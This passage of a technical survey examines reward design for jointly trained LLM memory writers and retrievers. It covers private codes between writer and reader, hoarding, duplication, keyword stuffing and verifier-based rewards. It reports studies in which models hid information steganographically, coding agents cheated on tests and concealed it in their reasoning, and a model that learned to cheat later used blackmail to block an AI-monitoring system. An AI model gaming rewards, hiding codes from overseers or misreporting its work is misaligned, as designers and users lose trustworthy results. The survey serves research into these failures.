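Joint training is also hard to keep stable. *Beyond Heuristics* (2025) attributes this to the fact that reading changes only the current context, while writing changes what remains in the store. A common response is to update one side at a time. *CoEvo-Mem* (2026), for example, alternates between updating its retrieval policy and updating the links and usefulness scores in its memory, while the model that answers questions stays frozen.

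Training the writer and reader in turns doesn't prevent them from developing a private code. In the signalling game, suppose the reader is fixed at r = 0.55 while the writer learns. The writer moves to w = 1. If the writer is then fixed while the reader learns, the reader moves to r = 1, so they have a private code after two turns.

*Uni-Mem* (2026) also alternates between training writing and retrieval, but on a safer schedule. It scores the writer's attempts without the learned retrieval, so a code that only the learned retriever can follow earns no reward. In the retrieval phase, all attempts use the same fixed store. The remaining loophole is that a single model performs both tasks, so a habit learned while retrieving could carry over to its writing through the shared parameters.

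None of these projects is known to have produced a private code. This is only weak evidence that none did, because a writer and retriever that shared one would do just as well on their own benchmark.

### MemBuilder's store with different readers

*MemBuilder* reports the result that comes closest to suggesting a private convention. Shen and colleagues kept the store from their trained writer and changed only the reader. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

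| Benchmark | Untrained Qwen3-4B as reader | Trained writer as reader | GPT-4.1 as reader | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 74.61 | 81.12 | 81.51 | 84.23 |
| LongMemEval | 75.00 | 83.00 | 82.50 | 85.75 |
| PerLTQA | 83.93 | 91.19 | 91.83 | 93.14 |

When both models read the trained writer's store, the trained writer scored higher than the untrained model, by 6.5 points on LoCoMo and 8.0 on LongMemEval. (An appendix gives 82.00% instead of 81.12% for the same pairing on LoCoMo.) Shen and colleagues suggest that training creates "implicit alignment between memory structure and the model's reasoning patterns".

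But training may simply have made Qwen3-4B a better reader. To write memories, it had to read a new session alongside 20 older entries, work out how they related, and keep track of dates. It first imitated Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 9,600 such examples, then practised during reinforcement learning. These skills would help it read any similar memory store. It had also been trained on the format, including how an update refers back to an older entry.

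The reward design is also evidence against a private code. GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions during training, so the writer was never rewarded for entries that only it could understand. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an outside model, also answered more LoCoMo questions from the trained writer's store (84.23%) than from a store it had written itself (82.61%).

Giving both versions of Qwen3-4B a store from another writer would help separate the two explanations. If the trained version's advantage were just as large with that store, it would be a better reader in general. Shen and colleagues tested other readers on Claude's store, but they did not test either version of Qwen3-4B on it.

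### Memory can transfer badly without joint training

Poor results with an outside reader don't by themselves show that the original pair had a private code. Models differ in how they write and reason, and a model's notes can suit it better than they suit other models even before any joint training.

*MemCollab* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompted models to distil problem-solving lessons from past attempts, then gave the lessons to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in percent on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems.

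| Memory given to the 7B model | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2 | 85.4 | 47.9 | 42.7 |
| From its own attempts | 60.0 | 86.2 | 50.2 | 42.7 |
| From a 32B model's attempts | 50.6 | 86.6 | 48.6 | 34.1 |
| From contrasts among its own attempts | 58.4 | 85.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |
| MemCollab | 67.0 | 87.4 | 57.6 | 74.4 |

The small model did worse with the larger model's memory than with no memory on MATH500 and HumanEval, and slightly better on the other two benchmarks. Chang and colleagues conclude that such memories mix useful knowledge with the habits of the model that produced them. The larger model's advice may also have been too hard for the smaller one to follow.

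Their remedy compares attempts by different models at the same task and stores what separated success from failure as something to do and something to avoid. This is meant to filter out each model's style. Mixing models clearly helped on MATH500, where contrasts among the small model's own attempts gave only 58.4%. On HumanEval, nearly all of the gain came from the comparison itself rather than from mixing models.

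*Rosetta Memory* measured the same kind of mismatch for factual notes. Yang and colleagues had seven language models write notes, then had each model answer questions from every model's notes, using 34 questions from each of two datasets. F1 was 13.7 points higher on HotpotQA and 25.9 points higher on 2WikiMultihopQA when the same model wrote and read the notes than when different models did. The models were not trained together, so a test for co-adaptation has to show that joint training increases this advantage.

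### Training the writer, the reader or both

*MemLife* offers the most direct comparison. Xiong and colleagues compared training both the writer and the retriever with training only one or neither, using recordings of six people. They tested each version on two other people from the same dataset (SuperMemory-VQA) and on EgoLifeQA, which has much longer recordings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

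| Trained parts | SuperMemory-VQA | EgoLifeQA |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56.50 | 52.80 |
| Writer | 60.35 | 56.60 |
| Reader | 61.00 | 51.40 |
| Both | 63.08 | 54.20 |

Training both the writer and the reader gave the best results on the familiar dataset, but on the unfamiliar one it did worse than training the writer alone. The reader's specialization is enough to explain this drop, since the reader got worse on EgoLifeQA even when it trained with an untrained writer, though co-adaptation could also produce the pattern.

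When Xiong and colleagues rewarded the reader for accuracy alone, it learned to answer after a single search. One search is often enough for a short history but not for a long one, so this raised accuracy to 66.13% on SuperMemory-VQA, where each question covers about four hours of video on average, but lowered it to 49.80% on EgoLifeQA, where the average is about 23 hours.

If the writer and reader had developed a code, training both should also have raised scores by more than the sum of the gains from training each alone. On SuperMemory-VQA, the separate gains were 3.85 and 4.50 points, 8.35 in total, but training both raised the score by only 6.58. The combined change on EgoLifeQA was also smaller than the sum. This is only mild evidence against a code, because the two improvements would overlap if they fixed the same mistakes, and that overlap could hide a code's effect. Xiong and colleagues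 also don't specify whether the writer and reader learned at the same time.

They then tested the trained writer's memories with a larger reader that had no part in training. Over five runs, writer training raised accuracy on EgoLifeQA by 4.16 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.36 to 6.96. On SuperMemory-VQA it lowered accuracy by 1.51 points, but the interval included zero. The larger reader scored 66.65% there with the untrained writer's memories and 68.22% with the original evidence, so better memories could hardly have raised its score. The gain on EgoLifeQA shows that at least some of what the writer learned was useful to a reader it had not trained with.

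### Rotating partners

The obvious way to discourage a private code is to train the writer with many readers. Suppose it trains with six in turn, and only one can decode its entries. A coded entry earns a reward of 1 with that reader and 0.5 with each of the others, an average of 0.58, while a plain entry earns 1 with all six.

Rotation fails if every partner in the pool learns alongside the writer, because they can all learn the same code, so some partners have to stay frozen. If a share f of the training episodes uses frozen readers, a code known to all the other readers earns an average reward of 1 − f/2. When the code reduces the length penalty by 0.05, plain language earns more once f is above 10%. The same reasoning applies to retrievers, so a designer could mix episodes that use the learned retriever with episodes that use BM25 or an untrained embedding model.

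*Rosetta Memory* is the nearest example. Yang and colleagues jointly train its two small models, the one that writes notes and the one that adapts them for each reader. Six frozen language models take turns, sometimes within a single question, and each small model receives a short profile of the language model it is working with. The probability of choosing language model k at a given step is proportional to

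$$d_k\,e^{-\eta\,\Delta R_k}$$

Here ΔR_k is how much the trained system improves on a simple memory that stores and shows everything, when model k handles every step. The distance d_k measures how much model k's profile differs from those already used for this question, and η sets how strongly the method favours models with smaller gains. With η at 1.2, a model whose gain is 0.2 lower gets about 1.27 times the weight.

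The complete system had the highest F1 on all three datasets: 65.8 on HotpotQA (against 55.2 for the best alternative), 61.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA (against 51.4) and 34.2 on MuSiQue (against 21.5). In the test with seven language models, four of which were not in the training pool, the advantage of having the same model write and read fell from 13.7 and 25.9 points to slightly below zero. When Yang and colleagues replaced some or all of the pool with models not used in training, the system kept its lead on 2WikiMultihopQA and in most tests on MuSiQue.

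These results show that notes can be made portable, but not how much rotation contributed, because there is no comparison with a version trained on a single language model. The two small models were also always trained together, so they could have adapted to each other even while the language models changed. The ablations, given here in F1, are relevant to this.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
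|---|---|---|---|
| Neither small model | 53.1 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Adapting model only | 45.5 | 47.9 | 25.1 |
| Writing model only | 60.4 | 49.0 | 27.2 |
| Both | 65.8 | 61.0 | 34.2 |

On every dataset, using both models together produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. On HotpotQA, using the adapting model alone did worse than using neither. This is the clearest sign of co-adaptation in any of these systems, although there are other possible explanations. The adapting model accepts only 512 tokens, so raw evidence may have been cut off where tidy notes would have fitted. Yang and colleagues also don't specify whether they retrained the remaining model after removing the other.

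Even if the writer and retriever did co-adapt, other models could still understand the notes. When the writing model was used alone, ordinary language models read its notes directly and did better than the untrained baseline on all three datasets.

Training with rotation takes more compute, since each partner has to read and answer. Yang and colleagues cite the number of model calls as a reason for their small test sets of 62 to 159 questions. Rotation can also leave some partners worse off. In a separate test of the worst result for each of the six language models, the system beat simple accumulation for four on HotpotQA and three on 2WikiMultihopQA.

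### Freezing partners and staying close to ordinary language

Freezing every partner is simpler than rotating them and prevents any new code from forming. However, the retriever then never improves, so the writer has to work around its faults and may learn wording that suits only that retriever.

Another remedy is to penalize the writer for drifting from the way it wrote before training. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

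$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_m \pi(m)\,\ln\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}$$

where π(m) is the probability that the trained writer produces entry m, and π₀(m) is the probability that the original writer would have produced it. Training subtracts β times this divergence from the objective. Yan and colleagues, Shen and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues all include such a term, mainly to keep training stable. In *MemLife* β is 0.01, and there is no run without the penalty to show what it prevented.

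As a simplified example, suppose the original writer would have recorded Ana's move as "blue" once in a million attempts, and the trained writer always does. The divergence is ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, so with β at 0.01 the penalty is 0.14. That is more than the 0.05 the code saves by being shorter, so the writer would keep to plain language.

A code made of ordinary phrases incurs a much smaller penalty. Suppose the original writer used "Ana lives in Lisbon" and "Ana's home is in Lisbon" equally often. The trained writer could use one phrase when Ana likes the city and the other when she doesn't. The log-probability ratio for each choice is only ln 2, or 0.69, which gives a penalty of 0.007. A reader trained with this writer could learn what each phrase signals, while anyone else would see two true sentences about where Ana lives.

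A stronger penalty would discourage this too, but would also slow useful changes. The untrained writer in *Mem-α* recorded too little, and a writer held close to that starting point would keep recording too little.

### What joint training can improve

The case for training the retriever is that relevant memories often don't resemble the question. In an example from *Madeleine*, a user says that learning to say no has reduced her stress. Months later, she writes that she took on a project anyway and is exhausted. An assistant should connect the two remarks, but they share almost no words or subject matter, so a retriever based on similarity is likely to miss the first one.

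Shi had language models invent people's lives and write pairs of remarks like these, then trained the retriever on them. It scores an entry m for a new remark q as

$$s(q,m)=\cos\big(E(q),E(m)\big)+\cos\big(E_\theta(q),E(m)\big)$$

where E is the original embedding model and E_θ is a copy that learns. The original similarity still counts, and entries keep their original embeddings. On LoCoMo-Plus, a benchmark of such indirect connections, the score rose from 39.7 to 52.4. On ordinary LoCoMo questions, three training runs gave 58.9, 59.2 and 60.0, against 59.1 without training.

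The trained retriever also worked with stores it had not trained on. In two existing memory systems, HyperMem and T-Mem, it scored 6.0 points higher than the same embedding model without this training. A retriever that had learned one writer's private code would not be expected to improve results on other systems' stores.

Retrieval got worse when Shi also trained the embeddings of the entries. The right memory was in the top ten in 69.6% of cases, compared with 78.8% when the entry embeddings were fixed and 71.1% with no training at all. Fixing them also let training compare each remark with thousands of possible memories at once, which may explain part of the difference.

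*Madeleine* has no trained writer, but a better retriever would weaken some of a writer's incentives to game its reward. If a single plain entry reaches the top-k 40% of the time, adding paraphrases and questions can raise the reward considerably. If training the retriever raises that rate to 95%, these additions can add at most five percentage points. *Learning User-Aware Recall* (2026) rewards its retrieval model both for finding the right evidence and for a correct answer. A writer trained alongside such a retriever would have less need to tailor its wording to the retriever, as long as some of its reward still came from partners that had not learned its habits.

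## Comparison with known cases of specification gaming

Researchers have rarely observed a trained memory writer gaming its reward, but they have documented similar behaviour in other systems trained on imperfect rewards. Those cases help show which of the four behaviours training can produce.

### When a reward can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy π is a way of acting, which here means a way of writing memories. Let J_proxy(π) be the average reward that a policy earns, and J_true(π) the average value of its results to the designer. The reward is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

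$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from π to π′ then raises the reward and makes the result worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot rewarded for cleaning certain rooms, and the same arithmetic applies to a memory store. Suppose a session with Ana contains three facts: her home city, her job's start date and her penicillin allergy. The reward is one point for each stored fact that the training questions cover.

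| Facts the questions cover | True value of each fact | Store with the higher reward | Store with the higher true value | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1, 1, 1 | Home only | Start date and allergy | yes |
| Home, start date | 1, 1, 1 | no conflict | no conflict | no |
| Home, start date | 1, 1, 3 | Home and start date | Allergy only | yes |

The middle row is safe only if the writer always produces the same store, but a language model samples its output, so its stores vary. A writer that always stores Ana's home and nothing else earns an average reward of 1, which is also its true value. A writer that always stores her allergy and stores her home 90% of the time earns an average of 0.9, although its true value is 1.9. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every randomised policy is possible, a reward is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly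 as the designer would.

Almost any retrieval-success reward is therefore hackable in this sense, but that doesn't mean training will exploit it. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with hand-made proxy rewards, in which training led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive and argues that reward hacking should mean falling below some threshold of true value. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the resulting formula:

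$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi^*_{\text{proxy}}) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π*_proxy is the policy that earns the most reward, and π_ref is a reference policy under which the reward must correlate with true value. For a memory writer, the natural reference is the same model before training. The near-verbatim stores in *Mem-α* probably don't count as hacking by this standard, because the untrained writer left out so much.

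### Noise, extremes and cobras

Goodhart's law, in its popular form, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this can happen, and the differences affect which remedies work.

In the *regressional* variant, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. An inaccurate store can earn full reward by luck, and asking more questions makes that less likely. In the *extremal* variant, optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer correlates with the goal. Retrieval counts can fail this way if training makes broad, uninformative entries common.

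Duplicates and question-like wording are closer to the *cobra effect*. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. A paraphrase that adds no information can similarly raise the reward without improving the memory store. Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't remove this incentive.

Private conventions fit these categories less well because the reader is part of the system that scores the store, so training it with the writer changes the measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes such co-adaptation between a model and its evaluator as a process that can reinforce or conceal reward hacking over time.

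### Too many critiques and too many emotions

The best-documented parallels to hoarding come from models that learned to pad their answers. A generative reward model reads two responses to a request, critiques them and picks the better one. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 20–30% of such models' correct choices came with flawed critiques, so they added a reward for matching critiques written by people. They first measured the match by recall, the share of human critiques that the model's critiques covered. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark scores.

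Recall had looked like a good measure before training. Its best version agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 46 of 49 critiques, more than any alternative they tried. The researchers switched to F1, which also falls when the model adds critiques that match nothing.

This case closely matches hoarding under a recall reward such as ReMemR1's. The match is looser for a store with a retriever, because the retriever keeps most surplus entries away from the reader and benchmark scores are therefore less likely to reveal the hoarding.

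Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectGPT-RL*, trained a model to describe people's emotions in videos without a fixed vocabulary. Their metric ignores synonyms, so redundant words don't lower the score, while each additional emotion might match the reference answer. The model began to produce long lists of emotion words.

To stop this, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty that depends on how much longer the list is than the reference. If the reference has two words and the model gives eight, their three versions multiply the reward by 0.14, 0.25 and 0.33. All three stopped the overlong lists and lowered the model's score by only 0.3 to 0.8 points, from 68.4. The strictest version also made the reward deteriorate during training. Lian and colleagues compared models with and without a penalty, so their evidence that it worked is better than Shen and colleagues' evidence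 for the length penalty in *MemBuilder*.

### Repeated critiques and stuffed keywords

The critique-writing model's behavior also parallels duplication. For longer training, Wang and colleagues used the F1 measure and a second model that estimated the score where there were no human critiques. Late in training, the critique-writing model repeatedly wrote identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long, and its critique reward rose while its reward for picking the better response fell. The researchers then instructed the model that compares critiques to check for repeated arguments first.

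This match is only partial. The repeated critiques presumably earned reward because the scoring system credited them more than once. A reward for correct answers gives no extra credit for identical memory entries, but *Fine-Mem*'s credit rule does.

Wording entries to match expected questions resembles keyword stuffing. Early search engines relied heavily on how often a page contained the search terms, so site owners repeated popular terms, sometimes in text the same colour as the background to hide them from visitors. An entry that repeats a likely question exploits BM25 in almost the same way.

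A memory writer has an incentive to limit stuffing that site owners don't have. Site owners want to outrank other people's pages, whereas a memory writer's entries compete only with each other. If a stuffed entry about Porto displaces the writer's own entry about Lisbon, the writer loses reward whenever a training question exposes the mistake.

### Hidden details in generated maps

The clearest precedent for a private convention comes from image translation. CycleGAN trains one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps into photographs. The maps have to look realistic, and the second network has to recover the original photograph from the map. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a CycleGAN trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. Its reconstruction of one photograph reproduced a pattern of black dots on a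 white roof, even though that part of the map looked solid grey.

The first network had hidden the missing details in tiny variations in the map's pixels. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any larger amount did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. The second network also adapted during training, so that smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph.

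CycleGAN's structure closely matches that of a memory writer and reader trained together, with the map in place of the memory store. Training also favored a hidden code, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a separate channel to the map for the extra details, so that the network no longer has to hide them. A looser length limit might have the same effect on a memory writer.

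A hidden code should form less easily in text than in CycleGAN's images. CycleGAN could change every pixel by an invisible amount, and training passed gradients through both networks. A memory writer has to choose whole words and learns only from scores.

### A gamed entry stays in the store

Padded critiques do no further harm once someone discards them, but a bad memory entry can affect later entries. Suppose the store still contains "Where does Ana live? Ana lives in Porto" after Ana has moved to Lisbon. When she talks about her new job, a writer that consults related entries may retrieve that one and record that she commutes from Porto to Setúbal. The new entry contains no stuffed question, so a filter for such questions would miss it. Retraining the writer wouldn't correct the entries already in the store.

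Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, observed something similar among coding agents. They trained small models that learned to cheat on programming tests, for example by adding a file that makes failed tests appear to pass. In each round, a cheating model and a model that had not learned to cheat attempted the same task, then saved their code and test results in a shared memory, which the second model could consult in later rounds. Several models in this second role began to cheat too, most often Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7.

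In a related experiment without the shared memory, each agent in a chain saw k programs that had passed the tests for the agent before it. While cheating is still rare, its share among passing programs is multiplied at each step by approximately

$$\mathcal{R}=\frac{k\,\theta_1}{u_0}$$

where θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one cheating program among the k, and u₀ is its success rate when it sees none. Suppose k is 5 and θ₁ is 0.05. If agents solve half the tasks honestly, R is 0.5 and cheating dies out. If they solve only a fifth, R is 1.25 and it spreads. A false memory could spread in a similar way if it led to new false entries faster than correct ones diluted them, but Hu and colleagues did not study models trained to write memories.

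The harm from a gamed memory may also appear much later. If a program games its tests, a programmer can expose it immediately by running a proper test. A false entry about Ana's allergies may cause no trouble until she asks about a medicine. A change in the questions can be enough to cause harm, even if the writer and the store stay the same.

### Gaming without intent

A model can game a reward without wanting it. Skalse and colleagues mention an electronic circuit, produced by artificial evolution, that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The circuit had no intentions, but the selection process kept it because it scored well.

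Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Maco-RL* of how strong such selection can be. In an early training run, 12.33% of a model's attempts at one type of programming task used reference code that the researchers had accidentally left accessible, and these attempts made up 42.84% of those that earned a reward. An attempt that used the leaked code was therefore about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't. Training on those rewards would favour using the leaked code, whatever the model was trying to do. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified.

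Intent matters more once the designer has closed a loophole. A writer that has merely picked up a rewarded phrase may keep using it after it stops earning reward, while one that deliberately pursues reward may look for another loophole. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left such active manipulation out of its analysis because the models it studied were not powerful enough. Models' explanations are a poor guide to intent. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the written reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the cheating by two Qwen models and nearly all of it by a Llama and a Gemma model, although nobody had trained them to conceal it.

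### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

A model that learns to game one reward may also behave worse on other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that learned reward hacking carried over to unfamiliar domains. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found effects beyond cheating when they trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and described possible cheats in the prompt.

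The model was then tested in unrelated scenarios. In one, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that monitors AI models. In another, it could falsely accuse a colleague of breaking financial rules to gain influence. Misaligned behaviour increased as the model learned to cheat, but did not increase in training runs where it never learned to cheat.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented this spread. Jose and Stastny also tried to teach it the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The resulting models approved of reward hacking when asked about it, but after learning to cheat they were more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents (average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). Some other open-weight models, however, have learned to cheat on programming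 tests with little or no change in similar scenarios.

No known study has tested whether a memory writer that games its reward also misbehaves elsewhere. Jose and Stastny attribute the spread of misbehavior from reward hacking to an association that models already have between reward hacking and misalignment. This association may be weaker for memory writers, because adding a paraphrase or a likely question to a note isn't obviously cheating, whereas making failed tests appear to pass is. Researchers could check by running the same scenarios on a memory writer before and after training.

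## Checking entries against their source

A designer can also score a write by comparing it with the session it came from, instead of by later answers. In the earlier example with Ana, a store that recorded "no allergies" earned full reward because no training question was about medicines. A model that compares the entry with the session can catch the error without such a question.

### A validity check without the session

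In *Mem-α*, Wang and colleagues reward the share of the writer's operations that a second model, Qwen3-32B, accepts as valid. The judge's instructions concern the form of an entry and don't tell it to compare the entry with the session. A summary fails if it is a placeholder, such as "Here are some rules" with no rules. An event should include what happened and when, and a fact should contain information about somebody or something. "On 3 May, Ana told the assistant that she has no allergies" has a date and an event, so it should pass even if Ana never said this.

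The check still helped. The average validation score was 0.642 with a weight of 0.1 on this reward and 0.543 with a weight of 0. (The recalculated average of 0.619 reduces the gain from about 0.10 to about 0.08.) On the test data, the score was 0.592 with the check and 0.445 without it. Wang and colleagues call the loss catastrophic, but on the validation data the writer trained without the check still scored much higher than the untrained model, which scored 0.389. Removing the check lowered the score most on TREC-C, where the writer stores labelled examples, and hardly changed it for personal events and dialogues. The check apparently taught the writer to produce usable entries, but these results don't show whether the entries became more truthful.

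The judge in *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each new entry with an annotation of what the writer should have stored. It scores the entry for correctness, completeness and freedom from invented content. A reward based on later answers does not require such annotations.

### TRUSTMEM's verifier

*TRUSTMEM* needs no annotations because its judge reads the source. The writer, again based on Qwen3-4B, processes text in chunks and can write, revise or remove entries after each one. A frozen language model, called the verifier, then sees the chunk, the writer's edits and the entries that those edits touched or retrieved. It checks three properties of the update:

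| Property | What the verifier checks | An update that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The store now holds the important information in the chunk | Leaves out Ana's penicillin allergy |
| Preservation | Valid older information survives unless there is a reason to change it | Deletes her sister's name while adding her new address |
| Faithfulness | The chunk or the earlier store supports everything added or changed | Records "no allergies" |

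The verifier gives the update a single score between 0 and 1, which enters the reward with a small weight:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{act}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{ver}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{eff}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{type}}$$

R_task is the answer score, R_act rewards edits that the system can execute, R_ver is the verifier's score, R_eff is the same compression term as in *Mem-α*, and R_type rewards specific, non-empty content.

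A weight of 0.1 may be too small to discourage a false entry that doesn't harm the answers. In the earlier example, stores A, B and C had four, two and five true entries out of five, and only A led to a wrong answer. The table shows the GRPO advantage each store receives if the verifier's score equals the share of true entries.

| Store | Answer reward only | Plus 0.1 × verifier score | Plus separately normalised verifier score |
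|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.41 | −1.41 | −1.15 |
| B | +0.71 | +0.57 | −0.63 |
| C | +0.71 | +0.83 | +1.78 |

With the weight of 0.1, training still reinforces store B, including its false allergy entry, though less than store C. In the last column, the verifier's scores are normalised separately and then added at full weight, so training discourages store B instead. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this approach, giving equal weight to an advantage for each memory operation and an advantage for the whole task.

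*TRUSTMEM* deals with the problem by ranking alternative updates. For each chunk, it takes several updates made from the same earlier store and picks the ones with the highest and lowest verifier scores. If the scores differ by more than 0.15, training adds the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\ln \sigma\big(0.1\,[\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}]\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. Δ_θ is the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that the writer assigns to the better and the worse update, and Δ_ref is the same difference for a frozen copy of the model. Minimising the loss makes the better update more likely relative to the worse one. In the example the pair would be C and B, so the ranking would favour C although both answer every question. The answer score plays no part in choosing the pair.

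### Better answers and fewer flagged errors

The ablations suggest that the ranking matters more than the added reward. The scores below are averages on the *Mem-α* validation data, in percent.

| Version | Retrieval questions | Labelling tasks | Summaries | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 76.4 | 70.1 | 22.6 | 66.3 |
| Verifier score as a plain reward, no ranking | 75.8 | 57.6 | 21.5 | 60.3 |
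| No verifier reward | 72.1 | 58.3 | 20.6 | 58.7 |
| No efficiency term | 71.1 | 66.9 | 18.8 | 61.8 |
| No reward for executable edits | 67.4 | 52.6 | 15.9 | 54.0 |

Adding the verifier's score as a plain reward gained only 1.6 points over no verifier reward. Ranking gained another 6.0 points, nearly all on labelling tasks. Removing the efficiency term lowered the score by 4.5 points, but removing the same term from *Mem-α* made almost no difference. This may be because the coverage check encourages the writer to store more, and the efficiency term counters that. *TRUSTMEM* doesn't report store lengths, which would help test this explanation.

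These figures are all answer scores. To measure errors in the store, *TRUSTMEM* has GPT-4o-mini examine each update and counts only errors serious enough to harm later use. GPT-4o-mini found omissions in 8.08% of the trained writer's updates, corruption in 0.14% and hallucination in 0.01%. The lowest rates among the other systems, calculated from the published reductions, were about 13.5%, 0.67% and 0.02%. Omission is the most common error in those systems too, so by this measure a store with good answer scores is missing information more often than it contains false information.

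The smallest rates are based on very few cases. Going by the dataset sizes in *Mem-α*, the validation data contain about 4,160 chunks, so a single faulty update would be 0.024% of the total, and the reported halving of hallucinations probably reflects a difference of one or two updates. For omissions, the judge is also instructed to consider whether a future assistant would probably answer incorrectly or fail the benchmark. There are no error rates for a version trained without the verifier, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the verifier.

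### Answers and stores rank systems differently

*HaluMem* evaluates what a memory system stores separately from the answers it gives, using conversations between an assistant and 20 simulated users. The conversations come with 14,948 annotated memories and 3,467 questions. In some conversations, the assistant mentions false details that the user never confirms, and the memory system should ignore them. Human reviewers checked more than half of the sessions and found 95.7% of the annotations they examined correct.

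In the table, recall is the share of annotated facts that a system recorded, and entry accuracy measures how faithful all its entries are to the conversation. Extraction F1 combines recall with the accuracy of only the entries that match an annotated fact. All figures are percentages, with those for MemOS taken from *HaluMem* and the rest from *TRUSTMEM*.

| System | Recall | Entry accuracy | Extraction F1 | Correct updates | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
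|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.07 | 59.55 | 79.70 | 62.11 | 67.23 | 15.17 |
| TRUSTMEM | 56.73 | 67.81 | 69.45 | 46.84 | 55.22 | 6.07 |
| Mem0 | 42.91 | 60.86 | 57.31 | 25.50 | 53.02 | 19.17 |
| Mem-T | 36.60 | 67.13 | 52.69 | 45.53 | 59.43 | 26.11 |
| AtomMem | 0.28 | 87.50 | 0.56 | 2.14 | 31.27 | 5.56 |

*TRUSTMEM* compares eight systems, not including MemOS. Mem-T answers the most questions correctly (59.43%, against 53.02% for Mem0), but its extraction F1 is lower than Mem0's (52.69 against 57.31). Mem-T is much better at updating old facts, which may explain part of its lead. It also leaves fewer questions unanswered. Of the questions that each system attempts, Mem0 gets 73% right and Mem-T 69%. A reward for correct answers would still favour Mem-T, although its store holds fewer of the annotated facts.

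*HaluMem* finds that the systems with the best answers also tend to do well at extraction and updating, and MemOS leads on both. (Some of the benchmark's authors work at the company that develops MemOS.) But MemOS extracted 71,793 memories, almost five for every annotated fact, and about 26,600 of them matched no annotated fact. Those entries don't affect F1, even if they are false, so a memory writer could store many of them without lowering its score.

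The reverse strategy is to write almost nothing. AtomMem has the highest entry accuracy in the table because it extracts so little, and it still answers 31.27% of questions correctly. This is probably because 828 of the questions are about things nobody mentioned, so the correct response is that the answer is unknown.

The writer trained in *TRUSTMEM* also looks worse on *HaluMem* than it did when judged by GPT-4o-mini. It missed 43% of the annotated facts, and its entry accuracy was 68%, which suggests many more inaccurate entries than the error rates of 0.14% and 0.01% do. The two evaluations used different data and scoring, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The writer's low share of wrong answers is also uncertain, because its correct, wrong and omitted answers add up to only 73.75%, compared with about 100% for the other systems.

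### How reliable the verifier is

Once a verifier's score is part of the reward, a writer can learn to satisfy the verifier instead of being accurate. How easy this is depends on which errors the verifier misses. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 391 entries written by existing systems. The conversation history didn't support 78 of the entries, and the models accepted between 59% and 89% of those.

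The verifier Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 90.1% of the supported entries and 80.8% of the unsupported ones when it could see passages from the wider history. Suppose a verifier this weak gave 1 point for each entry it accepted, and that score had a weight of 0.1 in the reward. Replacing an unsupported entry with a supported one would raise the expected reward by 0.009, which is less than the gain from one more correct answer in a hundred. The verifier in *TRUSTMEM* gives graded scores and may be better at telling supported entries from unsupported ones, but the paper doesn't test its accuracy.

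Some of the hardest errors to catch link true facts in a way the source doesn't support. If Ana mentions her new job and her move to Lisbon, the memory writer may record that she moved because of the job. A verifier finds support for both facts and can miss that Ana never gave a reason. If the model that wrote the training questions made the same inference, an answer based on the entry would be marked correct, and the entry would be rewarded.

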